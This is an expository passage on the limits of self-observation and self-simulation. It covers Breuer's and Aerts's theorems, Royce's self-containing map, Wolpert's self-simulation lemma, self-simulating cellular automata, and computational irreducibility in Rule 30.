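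The theorem guarantees that some pair of states is indistinguishable, but not that any particular pair is. In Mayburov's example, the observer and the measured object may be in a combination of two outcomes after a quantum measurement, or in just one of them, selected at random. The observer's restricted state is the same in both cases when averaged over many runs, but it differs in a single run, so the theorem does not apply to this pair. Mayburov concludes that Breuer's approach, within standard quantum mechanics, does not explain why observers see one definite outcome.

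Breuer's theorem goes further than the counting bound because it also holds when the observer has infinitely many states. In an idealised classical world, a position has endlessly many decimal digits, and one number can store two others by alternating their digits, so counting sets no limit on what a part can record. But if the rest of the system can change while the observer stays exactly the same, the observer still cannot distinguish all the states of the whole system.

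The theorem also concerns what the observer can tell, whereas the bound concerns whether a report is true. The five-bit report is true when *m* is 56, but the same report is present and false when *m* is anything from 57 to 63. The machine cannot tell from the five bits alone which case it is in. If its design guaranteed that the last three bits were always 000, five bits would be enough, but the third assumption would fail because the machine would have only 32 possible states, one for each state of the observer.

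Some physicists want the stronger conclusion that a system cannot measure itself. Supporters of Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that facts about a system are always relative to some other system, commonly add this claim. Brown (2009), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and the Determinacy Problem*, cites Breuer to support the view that *complete* self-measurement is impossible. Robson (2023), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality*, notes that others have disputed whether impossibility theorems settle the matter, and therefore adopts the rule against self-measurement as an axiom. Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021), in *A reply to Rovelli's response to our "Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics"*, object that a system with several parts can have internal variables correlated with each other.

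That objection seems right for ordinary self-measurement. A computer can use a thermometer inside its own case to get information about itself. Breuer's theorem allows this, since it rules out only a measurement that would distinguish every state from every other. A complete ban on self-measurement needs a further argument from quantum theory or, as in Robson's paper, an axiom.

### Aerts's diagonal argument

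Breuer's proof requires the system to contain something besides the observer. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, tried to show that observers cannot fully observe their own states even when they examine only themselves.

Aerts considers properties that an observer tests by answering yes or no. A property is classical if either it or its opposite definitely holds before the test. An observer is perfect with respect to a classical property if it answers correctly whatever state the system is in. Aerts also requires that the observer be able to swap its answers to test for the opposite property. Otherwise a device stuck on "yes" would seem to observe correctly whenever the property held.

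Being a perfect observer of something is a property of the observer, and Aerts asks whether the observer can test for this. In the proof, Aerts considers a state in which the observer reports that it is not perfect. Aerts argues that if this report is correct, the observer has observed perfectly and should have reported the opposite. Aerts compares this with the liar paradox and concludes that no observer can perfectly observe all the properties that make up its own state.

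The proof has a weak step, though. It starts with an observer that is perfect about some property, such as whether a switch is on. The question is then whether the observer can also be perfect about its own perfection regarding the switch. To get the contradiction, the proof assumes that an observer that answers this question correctly must also be right about the switch. That doesn't follow, because an instrument can correctly report that it is bad at reading the switch.

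A simpler version avoids the problem. It follows a scheme that Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, adapts from the mathematician Noson Yanofsky. Suppose an observer can be in state A, B or C, and that its state determines how it answers when it examines a system in any of those states:

| State of the observer | Answer about A | Answer about B | Answer about C |
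|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |

The answers the observer gives about its own state lie on the diagonal and are yes, no, yes. Only in state B does it answer "no" about its own state, so a correct test for this property would give the answers no, yes, no. A row constructed this way cannot appear in its table, because it differs from the row for A in the answer about A, from the row for B in the answer about B, and so on. However many states the observer has, none of them lets it test for this property correctly in every case. This is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

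The diagonal argument adds to both earlier results. It needs no part of the system outside the observer, and it applies even when *r* equals *n*. A state that "describes" itself by being itself still does not answer every question about itself correctly. The argument also identifies a specific property that the observer must get wrong, while Breuer's proof shows only that some pair of states looks the same.

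The property is odd because it is about the answer that the observer is giving. A second observer can easily check it, and Aerts agrees that a second observer could establish whether the first is perfect. The second would then face the same question about itself. Aerts also accepts that real observers can observe many properties correctly with high probability, but holds that they cannot confirm from the inside that an observation was perfect.

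### Does an agent need the whole record?

One mostly correct response to all three arguments is that an agent has no reason to distinguish all its states. A person deciding whether to eat needs to know whether they are hungry, not where every molecule in their stomach is. The eight-bit machine could use five of its bits to keep always-correct answers to up to five yes-or-no questions about the other three. The results matter for claims of *complete* self-knowledge and for any plan that needs every bit, such as restarting an agent exactly where it left off.

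Outside storage is useful for restarting. Computers routinely save the contents of their memory to a disk, and nothing above prevents the disk from holding an exact copy of what was in memory at the time of saving. But if the agent then uses the disk as part of its own memory, its exact state includes the disk. Suppose the eight-bit machine acquires an eight-bit notebook. The two together have 65,536 possible states, and an eight-bit report in the notebook can correctly describe the whole in at most 256 of them. A decoder that writes out the notebook's contents twice reaches this limit because, as with a mirrored memory, it is right whenever the two halves match.

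Nothing lies outside the universe, so no external storage can record its state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Breuer's theorem implies that a quantum state of the universe including every correlation between its parts would contain information that no observer could obtain, even in principle. The physicists Louis Crane and Lee Smolin therefore proposed dividing the universe in two and using a quantum state only to predict what one part would observe about the other.

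Another response is that an agent's program text may be all that matters. Svozil presents the recursion theorem, which makes that text available, alongside an argument that a system's measurements of its own state have limits. The text is enough to predict some programs. If a chess program chooses each move from the position on the board, with no other memory and no randomness, its text and the board determine its next move. If the program also keeps notes on its opponent's habits, two copies with the same text may play differently, and predicting either one requires its notes as well. An agent's text alone is less useful for predicting its behaviour when that behaviour depends more on what it has learned.

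### A map of England on English soil

In *The World and the Individual* (1899), the philosopher Josiah Royce gave a well-known example of a description inside the thing it describes. He imagined a map of England, exact in every detail, drawn on a patch of ground in England. Because the map is part of England, it has to include a map of itself, which has to include another, and so on without end. Royce considered the map a coherent example of an infinite system that represents itself, and he argued that reality as a whole was such a system.

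If detail has no limit, Royce was right that the map is coherent. Suppose England is 600 kilometres long and the map is 600 metres long, a scale of one to a thousand. The map's picture of itself is 60 centimetres long, the picture within that is 0.6 millimetres long, and the series shrinks towards a single point. To find that point in one dimension, suppose the map begins 100 kilometres from one end of England. A place *x* kilometres from that end is marked on the map at 100 + *x*/1000 kilometres. The two positions are the same when *x* is 100/0.999, or about 100.1 kilometres. This is a fixed point of the mapping, where the mark on the map lies exactly on the place it represents.

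The mapmaker can complete such a map for any landscape. The countryside outside the patch determines most of the map, which determines most of the smaller map inside it, and so on, until only the single point remains. The map covers about a millionth of the area of England and leaves nothing out. No finite memory could record its full state in so small a report for every possible arrangement of its other bits.

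Breuer's theorem applies even to this perfect map. Unlimited detail allows the map to be accurate, but someone who could see only the map couldn't verify that it is. If a tree fell in Yorkshire and nobody redrew the map, it would look just as it did before, though it would now be wrong.

On real ground, the fifth map in the series, counting the full-sized one, would be 0.6 nanometres long, or a few atoms across. The sixth would be smaller than an atom. Suppose instead that England and the map both consist of indivisible coloured tiles one metre square. The map has about a millionth of England's tiles, so the counting bound applies. An exact map is possible if England is regular enough, for instance if every tile outside the map is the same green, but impossible for almost any other arrangement.

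A mapmaker can do much better if the marks on the map are finer than the features it has to show. Suppose the map has to show features only down to one metre, and its dots are one millimetre across. It can then show all of England, including itself. Its picture of itself is 600 dots long, and each dot gives the overall colour of one square metre of the map. The picture inside that one would be 0.6 millimetres long, smaller than a single dot, so the mapmaker can stop. The map is then complete at a resolution of one metre, but it doesn't record the colours of its own individual dots, which someone would need to copy it exactly.

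## Running oneself step by step

A simulation is a process, unlike a map, which needs no further work once drawn. An agent that simulates itself must use its own steps to run the simulation. Those steps are part of what it is simulating, so a self-simulation can run short of time as well as space.

### Running to the end

By the recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text and run it. Suppose a program R does the following with any input *w*:

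1. Obtain R's own text.
2. Run that text on *w*, step by step, until it finishes.
3. Give the result of that run as the answer.

R never finishes. Suppose it finished after T steps. In line 2, R simulates a complete run of R on *w*, which also has T steps because it is the same program with the same input. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, line 2 takes at least T steps. Obtaining the text and giving the answer take at least one more, so R needs at least T + 1 steps, which is a contradiction. This argument holds for every finite T and doesn't depend on what R would do with the result of the simulation.

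A short Python program behaves this way:

```
s='t="s="+repr(s)+";exec(s)";exec(t);print("done")';exec(s)
```

Like the program that counted its own characters, this program assembles its own text and names it `t`. It then runs `t`, which assembles the text again and runs it again, so no run ever reaches the instruction to print "done". On a real computer, Python stops with an error after a few hundred nested runs, because each unfinished run takes up memory and Python limits how many can be open at once.

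The proof assumes that a simulated step takes at least one real step. This is not always true when a machine works out what another process will do. Two ticks of the eight-bit machine have the same effect as replacing *m* with the remainder when 25*m* + 18 is divided by 256, so a simulator can skip every other state. A simulator that does this is no longer running the machine step by step.

If steps could be arbitrarily short, R might finish. Suppose the outermost run spent 1,000 steps' worth of time on its own work, the run inside it spent half as much, the next half as much again, and so on. The total would be 2,000 steps' worth of time. Royce's map is the spatial counterpart, since it can contain endless smaller maps if detail has no limit. A computer with a shortest possible step can't do this, because the eleventh run would have less time than one step takes.

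### Running part of the way

A program that runs itself for a set number of steps, instead of to the end, can finish. Suppose a program takes 100 steps to obtain its own text and then spends ten real steps on each simulated one. If it has to report the exact state it was in after its first 1,000 steps, it finishes the simulation at step 10,100.

After 1,000 steps, the simulated program has spent 100 steps obtaining its text and 900 steps simulating the first 90 steps of another copy. That innermost copy is still obtaining its text, so it has not begun to simulate anything. The regress has to end because each copy is at an earlier step than the copy simulating it, and a decreasing series of whole numbers cannot go on forever. The report is exact, but it is 9,100 steps out of date when the program completes it.

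### Can a universe contain its own simulation?

The same issue arises on a larger scale in discussions of the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a computation running on a computer. In *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) argue that "simulation from within", in which a computer exactly simulates the universe that contains it, is impossible.

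In one argument, Neukart and colleagues conclude that an exact simulation cannot run ahead of the universe, though they allow that it might keep pace. Suppose that by eleven o'clock a computer has worked out the state of the universe at noon, including its own state. If it then starts working out the state at one o'clock, its memory at noon will differ from what it predicted. The argument fails as it stands, because an exact simulation would have included the computer's move to the new task and whatever prompted it. Their conclusion about running ahead is still largely right, but for another reason, and an exact simulation cannot be expected to keep pace either.

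They also argue that a simulated computer would have to simulate the universe and itself, as would the computer inside that simulation, and so on until the resources ran out. This is a good objection to a program like R, but it does not apply to one that simulates its universe only up to a chosen moment, for the reason shown in the 1,000-step example.

The argument from size is harder to answer. Neukart and colleagues put the number of particles in the universe at between 10⁷⁸ and 10⁸². They reason that fully representing a quantum system requires another system at least as complex, so the computer would have to be at least as big as the universe. This argument is close to a physical version of the counting bound, and it applies to any computer that can use only a fixed part of the universe.

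Wolpert (2025) proved in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that some universes can simulate themselves exactly. In the proof, the computer running the simulation has a memory that can grow.

### Wolpert's self-simulation lemma

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which includes everything else, even the people running the computer. The environment can be as large as one likes, but its number of possible states is finite and never grows. The computer holds a finite amount of information at any moment, but it can always add more memory. Time passes in discrete steps, and the universe's initial state determines its state at every later step. A "universe" in this sense may be only part of a physical universe, described at some chosen level of detail.

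The proof makes two assumptions:

- The *physical Church–Turing thesis* holds for this universe. A Turing machine can compute the state of the universe at any later time from its state at the start.
- The *reverse physical Church–Turing thesis* also holds. The computer in this universe can do whatever any Turing machine can do. The proof uses a slightly stronger form, in which the computer starts out holding only its program and then reads its data from the environment.

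Wolpert does not claim that our universe satisfies either assumption, and notes that cosmology might rule out the second even if the first is true. One might object that no universe could satisfy both, because a computer that could simulate itself and everything else in the universe would seem to be more powerful than itself. Wolpert compares this objection to old arguments that nothing could copy itself without being destroyed, which von Neumann's self-reproducing machine refuted.

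Choosing which program to load is also a practical puzzle, because the program has to describe a universe in which the computer is running that very program. Giving a universal machine its own text is not enough. If it receives this text together with an input *w*, it simulates a universal machine running on *w*. But its own input is longer than *w*, since it also includes the text, so it is not simulating its own run. To describe its own run, the input would have to include a description of the entire input, which would make it infinitely long.

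The recursion theorem solves this problem by letting the program compute its own text. For a chosen time, such as noon, the proof goes as follows.

1. Consider this job: given any program *p* and any starting state *w* of the environment, work out the exact state of the whole universe at noon if the computer starts with *p* and the environment starts in *w*. By the first assumption, some Turing machine can do this job and always finishes.
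2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program *n*\* that takes only *w* as input and does the same job with its own text in place of *p*.
3. Load *n*\* into the computer. By the second assumption, the computer reads the environment's actual starting state, runs *n*\* on it and eventually finishes.
4. The output is the state at noon of a universe in which the computer started with *n*\* and the environment started as it really did. That is the actual universe, so the output is the exact state of everything at noon, including the computer.

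Let *g*(*t*, *w*, *p*) be the state of the universe at time *t* if it starts with environment *w* and program *p*. The program *n*\* satisfies *n*\*(*w*) = *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*\*) for every *w*.

The same program works whatever state the environment starts in. The chosen time is built into the program, so predicting the state at one o'clock instead of noon generally requires a different program, but a mechanical procedure can write the program for any time from the universe's laws. Wolpert illustrates this with a laptop that has extendable memory. Its owner loads the program, lets the laptop take in the exact state of its surroundings, including the owner, and then isolates it. Eventually the laptop's memory contains the state everything was in at noon, including whatever the laptop was calculating then.

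This is compatible with the limits on recording one's own exact state. The counting bound covers every state the computer might be in, but here the computer always starts with the same program. Only the environment's starting state varies, and the computer reads that in. Breuer's theorem is about what an observer can tell about the present, while the computer's record is of the past.

The lemma assumes that the computer can obtain an exact description of its environment. This is a serious problem in a quantum universe, because no device can read an unknown quantum state exactly. Neukart and colleagues also raise this objection, and Wolpert's proof does not resolve it, since it covers only universes that evolve deterministically. Wolpert suggests handling chance by supplying random bits as an extra input, which covers ordinary randomness but does not help a computer read a quantum state.

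### Why the record is always late

Wolpert also proved that the output always arrives after the time it describes. The proof assumes that the computer stops when it finishes, with only the output in its memory. Suppose it could finish by noon with a description of the universe at noon.

1. The computer has stopped, so its memory at noon contains exactly the output.
2. The output consists of a description of the environment at noon and a description of the computer's memory at noon.
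3. The computer's memory at noon therefore consists of a description of the environment and a complete description of that same memory.
4. If the environment has more than one possible state, describing it takes at least one bit. The memory would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

This is the old regress argument against self-description. It fails for program text, but it is sound here because the record has to spell out the exact current state of the memory that contains it.

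However, Wolpert's proof needs an encoding that spells out both the description of the environment and the description of the memory in full. Suppose the environment changes slowly, and by eleven o'clock the computer has worked out what the environment will be like at noon and stopped with only that description in its memory. Without this requirement, a decoder could recover the exact state of everything at noon an hour early by reading the memory twice, once as a description of the environment and once as a description of the memory itself. A decoder could read the eight-bit machine's notebook twice in the same way.

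This exception doesn't let a computer run itself step by step ahead of time. The computer could predict its state at noon only because it would be idle from eleven onwards. A computer that simulates each of its own steps up to noon, using at least one step for each, can't finish by noon however it encodes the result. As with R, the simulated steps alone would use up all the time until noon, and the computer also has to obtain its program's text.

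The delay need not grow steadily. Different times can require different programs, so the record for one o'clock may be ready before the record for noon, as long as it arrives after one o'clock.

### Counting, waiting and reconstructing

The lemma lets the computer arrive at its answer in any way, including some that look like cheating. In Wolpert's most blatant example, the computer stays blank until the chosen time and then copies down the state of the environment. The copy correctly describes everything at that time, because the computer itself was blank. To prevent this, Wolpert considers shielded computers, which have no contact with their environment after an early stage.

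A shielded computer can still do it simply. Suppose the environment is the eight-bit machine, starting at 22, and the chosen time is tick 4. The computer has a tape it can extend and a processor that reads and writes it. The tape initially holds the chosen time, the environment's starting value and a counter.

1. At the start, the tape contains 4, 22, 0.
2. For four ticks, the computer only adds 1 to the counter. At tick 4 the tape contains 4, 22, 4, and the environment has reached 138, though the computer has not calculated that yet. Call the processor's state at this moment *r*₄.
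3. The computer adds *r*₄ to the tape. The programmer can write this value into the program in advance, because the processor always reaches this point in the same state.
4. The computer makes another copy of 22 at the end of the tape and applies the machine's rule to it four times, which gives 138. The tape now contains 4, 22, 4, *r*₄, 138.

These five entries are the exact state of everything at tick 4. The first three are the tape's contents, the fourth is the processor's state, and the last is the environment's state. If each simulated tick takes three real ticks and the bookkeeping takes two, the record is ready at tick 18. By then it no longer matches the current state, because the environment's value is 8 and the tape has five entries instead of three.

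Wolpert regards this as a milder form of cheating, since the computer does nothing but count until the chosen time. A nested version keeps it busy. The computer drops the counter on the tape and copies the environment's starting value onto it. It then works out what the whole universe was like when it finished copying, then what it was like when it finished *that* calculation, and so on. Suppose the first copy takes two ticks and the other costs are as before:

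| Tick | Tape | Processor and clock | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | *r*₂ | 56 |
| 10 | 22, *r*₂, 56 | *r*₁₀ | 160 |
| 36 | 22, *r*₂, 56, *r*₁₀, 160 | *r*₃₆ | 42 |

The tape at tick 10 contains everything in the row for tick 2, the tape at tick 36 contains everything in the row for tick 10, and the tape at tick 116 will contain everything in the row for tick 36. The computer never has to copy its old tape because it only adds to the end, so the old tape remains as the first part of the new record.

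This method records only some moments, and they get further apart. Between ticks 2 and 10, the computer simulates two ticks of the environment. That takes eight ticks, so it has eight to simulate in the next round and 26 in the round after that. Each gap is about three times the one before. After twenty rounds, the tape has 41 entries, and its latest record is more than ten billion ticks old.

An agent can therefore reconstruct its own past exactly, given enough time and memory, without an endless series of agents inside agents. Wolpert writes that if the lemma applied to us, there would be an infinite regress of copies of us, each running a computer that contains the next, and that no experiment could tell us which copy we were. The mathematics does not seem to require this regress. The computer that counts and waits contains no running copy of itself. A step-by-step simulation contains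 finitely many copies at any given time, because each copy has completed fewer steps than the one simulating it. If the simulation went on forever, the nest could keep getting deeper, but its depth would always be finite.

### Fixed and extendable memory

A full record of an earlier moment includes everything in the computer's memory at that moment, plus the state of the processor and the environment, so it needs more room than the computer was using at the time. In the counting example, the tape grew from three entries to five.

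A computer with a fixed memory can do this for a while. If most of its memory is blank at that moment, it can store the record in the blank cells, and a decoder can add back the blanks that were there. A computer running the nested version would eventually fill its memory and have to stop or erase something.

In one sense, the eight-bit machine always has a complete record of its past, because its rule is reversible. If *m* is 138 now, it must have been 27 one tick ago and 56 the tick before that. But the machine has no spare memory for consulting this record, just as it has none for consulting the record of its present state.

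Much of the disagreement about simulation from within also comes from whether the computer's memory is fixed or extendable. Neukart and colleagues assume a computer built from a universe's limited supply of particles. Wolpert's computer can keep adding memory, and the new memory does not come out of the environment it has to describe. If a laptop's new memory chips came from matter that was already part of the environment, the universe would have a fixed number of states, the computer could not keep growing, and the second assumption would be false. Both sides can be right about the kind of universe they describe. Even a universe with room for the computer might not have the energy to run it. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) uses the link between information and energy to argue that a simulation of our universe is nearly impossible. Wolpert's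 proof does not settle whether such a simulation is physically feasible.

### Cellular automata that simulate themselves

In a cellular automaton, the entire grid can simulate another grid that follows the same rule, with no division between computer and environment. Törmä (2021), in *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata*, gives an exact definition for automata whose cells form a line. Let φ and ψ be two such automata. Suppose a code α turns each possible state of a ψ cell into its own distinct block of *Q* φ cells. Then φ simulates ψ if, for some number of steps *U* and every arrangement *x* of ψ cells,

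φᵁ(α(*x*)) = α(ψ(*x*)).

In words, encoding an arrangement and then running φ for *U* steps gives the same result as running ψ for one step and then encoding. A block of *Q* cells in φ stands for one cell in ψ, and *U* steps of φ stand for one step of ψ. The full definition also lets the blocks shift sideways. An automaton simulates itself when φ and ψ are the same. Every automaton does this trivially when *Q* and *U* are both 1. Each cell then stands for itself, so the interesting cases have larger blocks.

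Törmä calls a block a colony and the *U* steps its work period. Each cell stores its position in the colony, the number of steps since the work period began, one bit of data about the simulated cell and one bit of a program. It also has two mailboxes for messages from neighbouring colonies. A work period goes like this:

1. Each cell copies its data bit into both mailboxes.
2. Over the next *Q* steps, the cells pass the contents of one mailbox to the left and the other to the right. Each colony now has its neighbours' data.
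3. A Turing machine's head starts at the left end of the colony. It reads the program, the colony's data and the messages, works out the simulated cell's next state and writes it over the old data.
4. When *U* steps have passed, the next work period begins.

With a suitable program, the colonies can simulate any rule that needs no more space and time than they have. To simulate their own rule, they need room to describe a cell as complicated as the cells they are made of. Large colonies have plenty of room for this. Suppose *Q* is 1,000 and *U* is a million. A cell then needs 10 bits for its position and 20 for its age, and the rest of its state is the same size however large the colony is. The description of one cell therefore takes up only a small part of a colony of 1,000 cells.

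The automaton's rule requires every colony to contain the right program, so a program that simulates the rule has to make sure that the simulated colonies contain it too. It can do this without containing a copy of itself, because it is already written along the colony in which the head is working, and the head can read any program bit it needs from there.

Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2010), in *1D Effectively Closed Subshifts and 2D Tilings*, describe the same method for tiles whose edges have to match. A designer can create tiles that force large blocks of tiles to obey any desired rules. The trick behind the recursion theorem lets the designer make these the same as the rules for single tiles, so that the blocks behave just like tiles. Durand and colleagues credit Péter Gács with first applying the trick to this kind of simulation.

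Gács used self-simulation to make automata reliable. A well-known conjecture stated that if every cell in a one-dimensional automaton has some chance of making any possible error at each step, the automaton must eventually lose all information about its initial state. In 1986 Gács disproved it with a self-simulating automaton that can store a bit indefinitely. According to Törmä, a majority vote among three cells removes isolated errors, and higher-level colonies find and repair larger bursts.

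These higher levels exist because the simulated cells follow the same rule as the real ones. If the starting arrangement contains the right program at every level, the simulated cells form colonies of their own, which simulate further cells. A second-level cell takes *Q* colonies of *Q* cells, or *Q*² cells, and each of its steps takes *U* work periods of *U* steps, or *U*² steps. With *k* levels of simulation, a top-level cell takes *Q*ᵏ real cells and each of its steps takes *U*ᵏ real steps. If *Q* is 1,000 and *U* is a million, a third-level cell needs a billion real cells and changes once every 10¹⁸ real steps. This design cannot avoid the slowdown, because a message takes *Q* steps to cross a colony, so *U* has to be larger than *Q*.

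An infinite line of cells can simulate the whole of itself in this way. Suppose it starts in an arrangement *x* that the code leaves unchanged, so that α(*x*) = *x*. Applying the definition *t* times shows that after *U* × *t* steps the line is in the state α(φᵗ(*x*)), so its colonies encode the state that the entire line was in at step *t*. The record is late, as with Wolpert's computer, and here the delay keeps growing. The line has room for the record because it is infinite and so has as many colonies as cells.

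A finite ring of cells doesn't have that advantage. If the ring has *L* cells and *Q* divides *L* evenly, it contains *L*/*Q* colonies, which can simulate a ring of *L*/*Q* cells under the same rule. The simulated ring is a different, smaller world. Simulating all *L* cells this way would take *L* × *Q* cells. With colonies of 1,000 cells, a ring of a billion cells can simulate a ring of a million, which can simulate a ring of a thousand, which can simulate a single cell.

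## Computational irreducibility and prediction without running

An agent that cannot simulate itself faster than it runs may still be able to predict its later state with a shorter calculation. The eight-bit machine's two-tick formula, 25*m* + 18, skips every other state. Applying it twice and taking remainders after division by 256, as in all these formulas, gives 113*m* + 212 for four ticks. Applying the new formula twice covers eight ticks, and three more doublings give *m* + 64 for 64 ticks. The machine also repeats itself every 256 ticks, so a million ticks have the same effect as 64. Starting from 22, it will hold 86 after a million ticks, and the lamp will be off.

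Some processes seem to be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can compute their later states with substantially less work than running them. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the physicist Stephen Wolfram dates the idea to his work in the early 1980s. Much of the discussion since then has been about elementary cellular automata. Each is a line of black or white cells, in which a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for updating the cells, and Wolfram gave each a number.

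### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If black is 1 and white is 0, the cell's new value is 1 when the sum of its neighbours' values is odd and 0 when it is even. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured black, because each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it.

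Counting from zero, entry *r* of row *n* in Pascal's triangle is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose *r* things out of *n*. Édouard Lucas found a quick test for whether this number is odd. It is odd exactly when, in binary, *n* has a 1 in every place where *r* has a 1.

Row 6, for example, is 110 in binary. Entry 2 is 010, and its only 1 lines up with a 1 in 110, so the cell is black. (The coefficient is 15.) Entry 3 is 011, whose last 1 lines up with a 0, so the cell is white. (The coefficient is 20.)

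One million is 11110100001001000000 in binary, which has twenty digits. Finding the colour of a cell in row one million therefore takes at most twenty comparisons, whereas running the rule that far takes about a trillion cell updates. The digits also give the number of black cells in the row. Seven of them are 1s, and *r* can have a 1 or a 0 in each of those places, so the row has 2⁷ = 128 black cells in a span of two million.

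The shortcut depends on the rule being a sum. Sums can be regrouped, so the pattern that grows from several black cells is the sum of the patterns each cell would produce alone. Starting with ten black cells therefore requires ten tests instead of one.

### Rule 30 and its three prize questions

In Rule 30, the new cell is black when exactly one of two conditions holds: the left neighbour *p* is black, or at least one of the cell *q* and the right neighbour *r* is black. The new cell's value is *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr*, again keeping only whether the total is odd or even. Without *qr*, this would be Rule 150, another sum with shortcuts like Rule 90's. Because of the product, the pattern from two cells is no longer the sum of the patterns from each.

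From a single black cell, Rule 30 produces stripes on the left and something that looks random over most of the rest. The column below the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this centre column:

1. Does it stay non-periodic for ever, or does it eventually start repeating?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
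3. Does finding the *n*th cell take at least on the order of *n* steps?

In October 2026 Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a web page about the problems, listed all three as open.

Mathematicians have made most progress on periodicity. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that two adjacent columns cannot both become periodic. A cell's colour, its right neighbour's colour and the cell's next colour together determine the colour of its left neighbour, so two adjacent columns determine every column to their left. If both columns repeated with some period from some row on, every column to their left would repeat with that period from the same row on. But a column far enough to the left is still white a full period after that row, because the growing pattern has not yet reached it. If it repeated, it would stay white forever, but it turns black when the pattern arrives.

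That argument does not work for a single column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) settled the simplest case by proving that no column can become permanently black or permanently white if the starting pattern has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. For a column to stay white forever, the row would need black cells in every other position, continuing infinitely to the left. A permanently black column would force the column to its left to be permanently white, which the same result rules out. If the starting pattern reaches *w* cells to either side of the centre, the centre column can begin with at most *w* + 2 cells of one colour. It is still unknown whether the centre column could settle into a repeating pattern of two colours, even one with period two.

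The column does not become periodic within its first billion cells, but this does not show that it never will. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays at one value for at least the next million.

In the column grown from a single cell, the first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones, very close to half, but a proof of equal frequencies exists only for random starting rows. In a predecessor of any given stretch of cells, the two rightmost cells can be chosen freely, and Rule 30 then determines the others one by one, moving left. Every stretch therefore has exactly four possible predecessors, so if all starting rows are equally likely, all later rows are too. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) presents a similar result for a family of rules, though its proof uses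 a lemma that fails when the quantities involved are correlated. The paper also notes that the result does not apply to the column grown from a single cell, which is one fixed sequence.

The question about effort is the one that bears on irreducibility. The obvious method takes on the order of *n*² cell updates. Wolfram tried neural networks and many statistical tests, found no regularity to exploit, and suspects that the rule is irreducible. His failure to find a shortcut is some evidence for this, but not proof.

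Rule 30 has shortcuts near its right-hand edge, where every diagonal parallel to the edge repeats with a period that is a power of two. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) describes a regular sequence there, in which the runs of black cells that end successive rows have lengths 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6 and so on. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives a formula for finding the value of a cell on the eighth diagonal with three of Lucas's digit tests, however far down the cell is.

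However, the centre column crosses to a deeper diagonal at every step, and Nersissian proved that the periods grow without limit. The 54th diagonal takes 4,194,304 rows to repeat. A long period does not rule out a short formula, but Nersissian points out that even if a formula exists, there is no bound on the work needed to find it. An agent that had to discover its own shortcut would have to count that work as part of making the prediction.

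### A formal definition

Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if no other method reaches its result with much less work, but this definition doesn't specify what counts as another method. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) tries to define the notion precisely.

The literal reading of computational irreducibility, in which the only way to reach state *n* is to go through every state before it, has been rejected because a program can avoid the earlier states without saving any work. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with black and white exchanged and change them back at the end. It would never compute the true earlier rows, but it would still compute just as many rows.

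A definition based on speed alone would also miss whether a program has to compute particular intermediate results. Computing *n*!, the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*, seems to take about *n* multiplications from scratch. But as Zwirn (2013) observed in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, the multiplications can be done in any order, so a program need not compute 1!, 2!, 3! and the rest along the way.

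Zwirn and Delahaye's definition covers any function *f* that assigns a whole number to each whole number *n*. The value *f*(*n*) could be the *n*th row of an automaton, coded as a number. It takes three steps:

- An *enumerating machine* for *f* is a Turing machine that, when asked for *f*(*n*), produces *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order until it gets there. Let *T*(*n*) be the time the fastest such machine takes, ignoring constant factors.
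- An *approximation* of an enumerating machine produces stand-ins *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ in order. One fixed helper machine must be able to turn each *r*ᵢ into *f*(*i*), in a time that becomes negligible compared with *T*(*i*)/*i*, the average cost of one value.
- The function is *computationally irreducible* if every machine that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

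In the example with exchanged colours, the stand-ins are the rows in the wrong colours, and the helper changes them back. Requiring the helper's time to be "negligible" turned out to be too strict. A row of Rule 30 has 2*n* + 1 cells, so writing it out takes about as long as the average time to compute a row, and no helper could be fast enough. Zwirn's 2013 version allows the helper time of the same order as that average.

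Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no machine can compute an irreducible function faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. The proof turns any supposed faster computation into an enumeration.

1. Take any machine M that computes *f*. Because *f* is irreducible, M produces stand-ins for all the earlier values as it works.
2. Build a second machine that does the same as M but pauses at each stand-in, uses the helper to turn it into the true value, writes that down and continues.
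3. This second machine enumerates *f*, so it takes at least about *T*(*n*) steps.
4. The pauses add too little to change the order of magnitude, so M must also take at least about *T*(*n*) steps.

This confirms that a program that must follow the path cannot go faster. It doesn't establish that any function is irreducible. Most of the difficulty lies in proving that *every* possible program follows the path, as the definition requires. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, reported that no one could yet prove this for any candidate, so even the existence of an irreducible function was an open problem.

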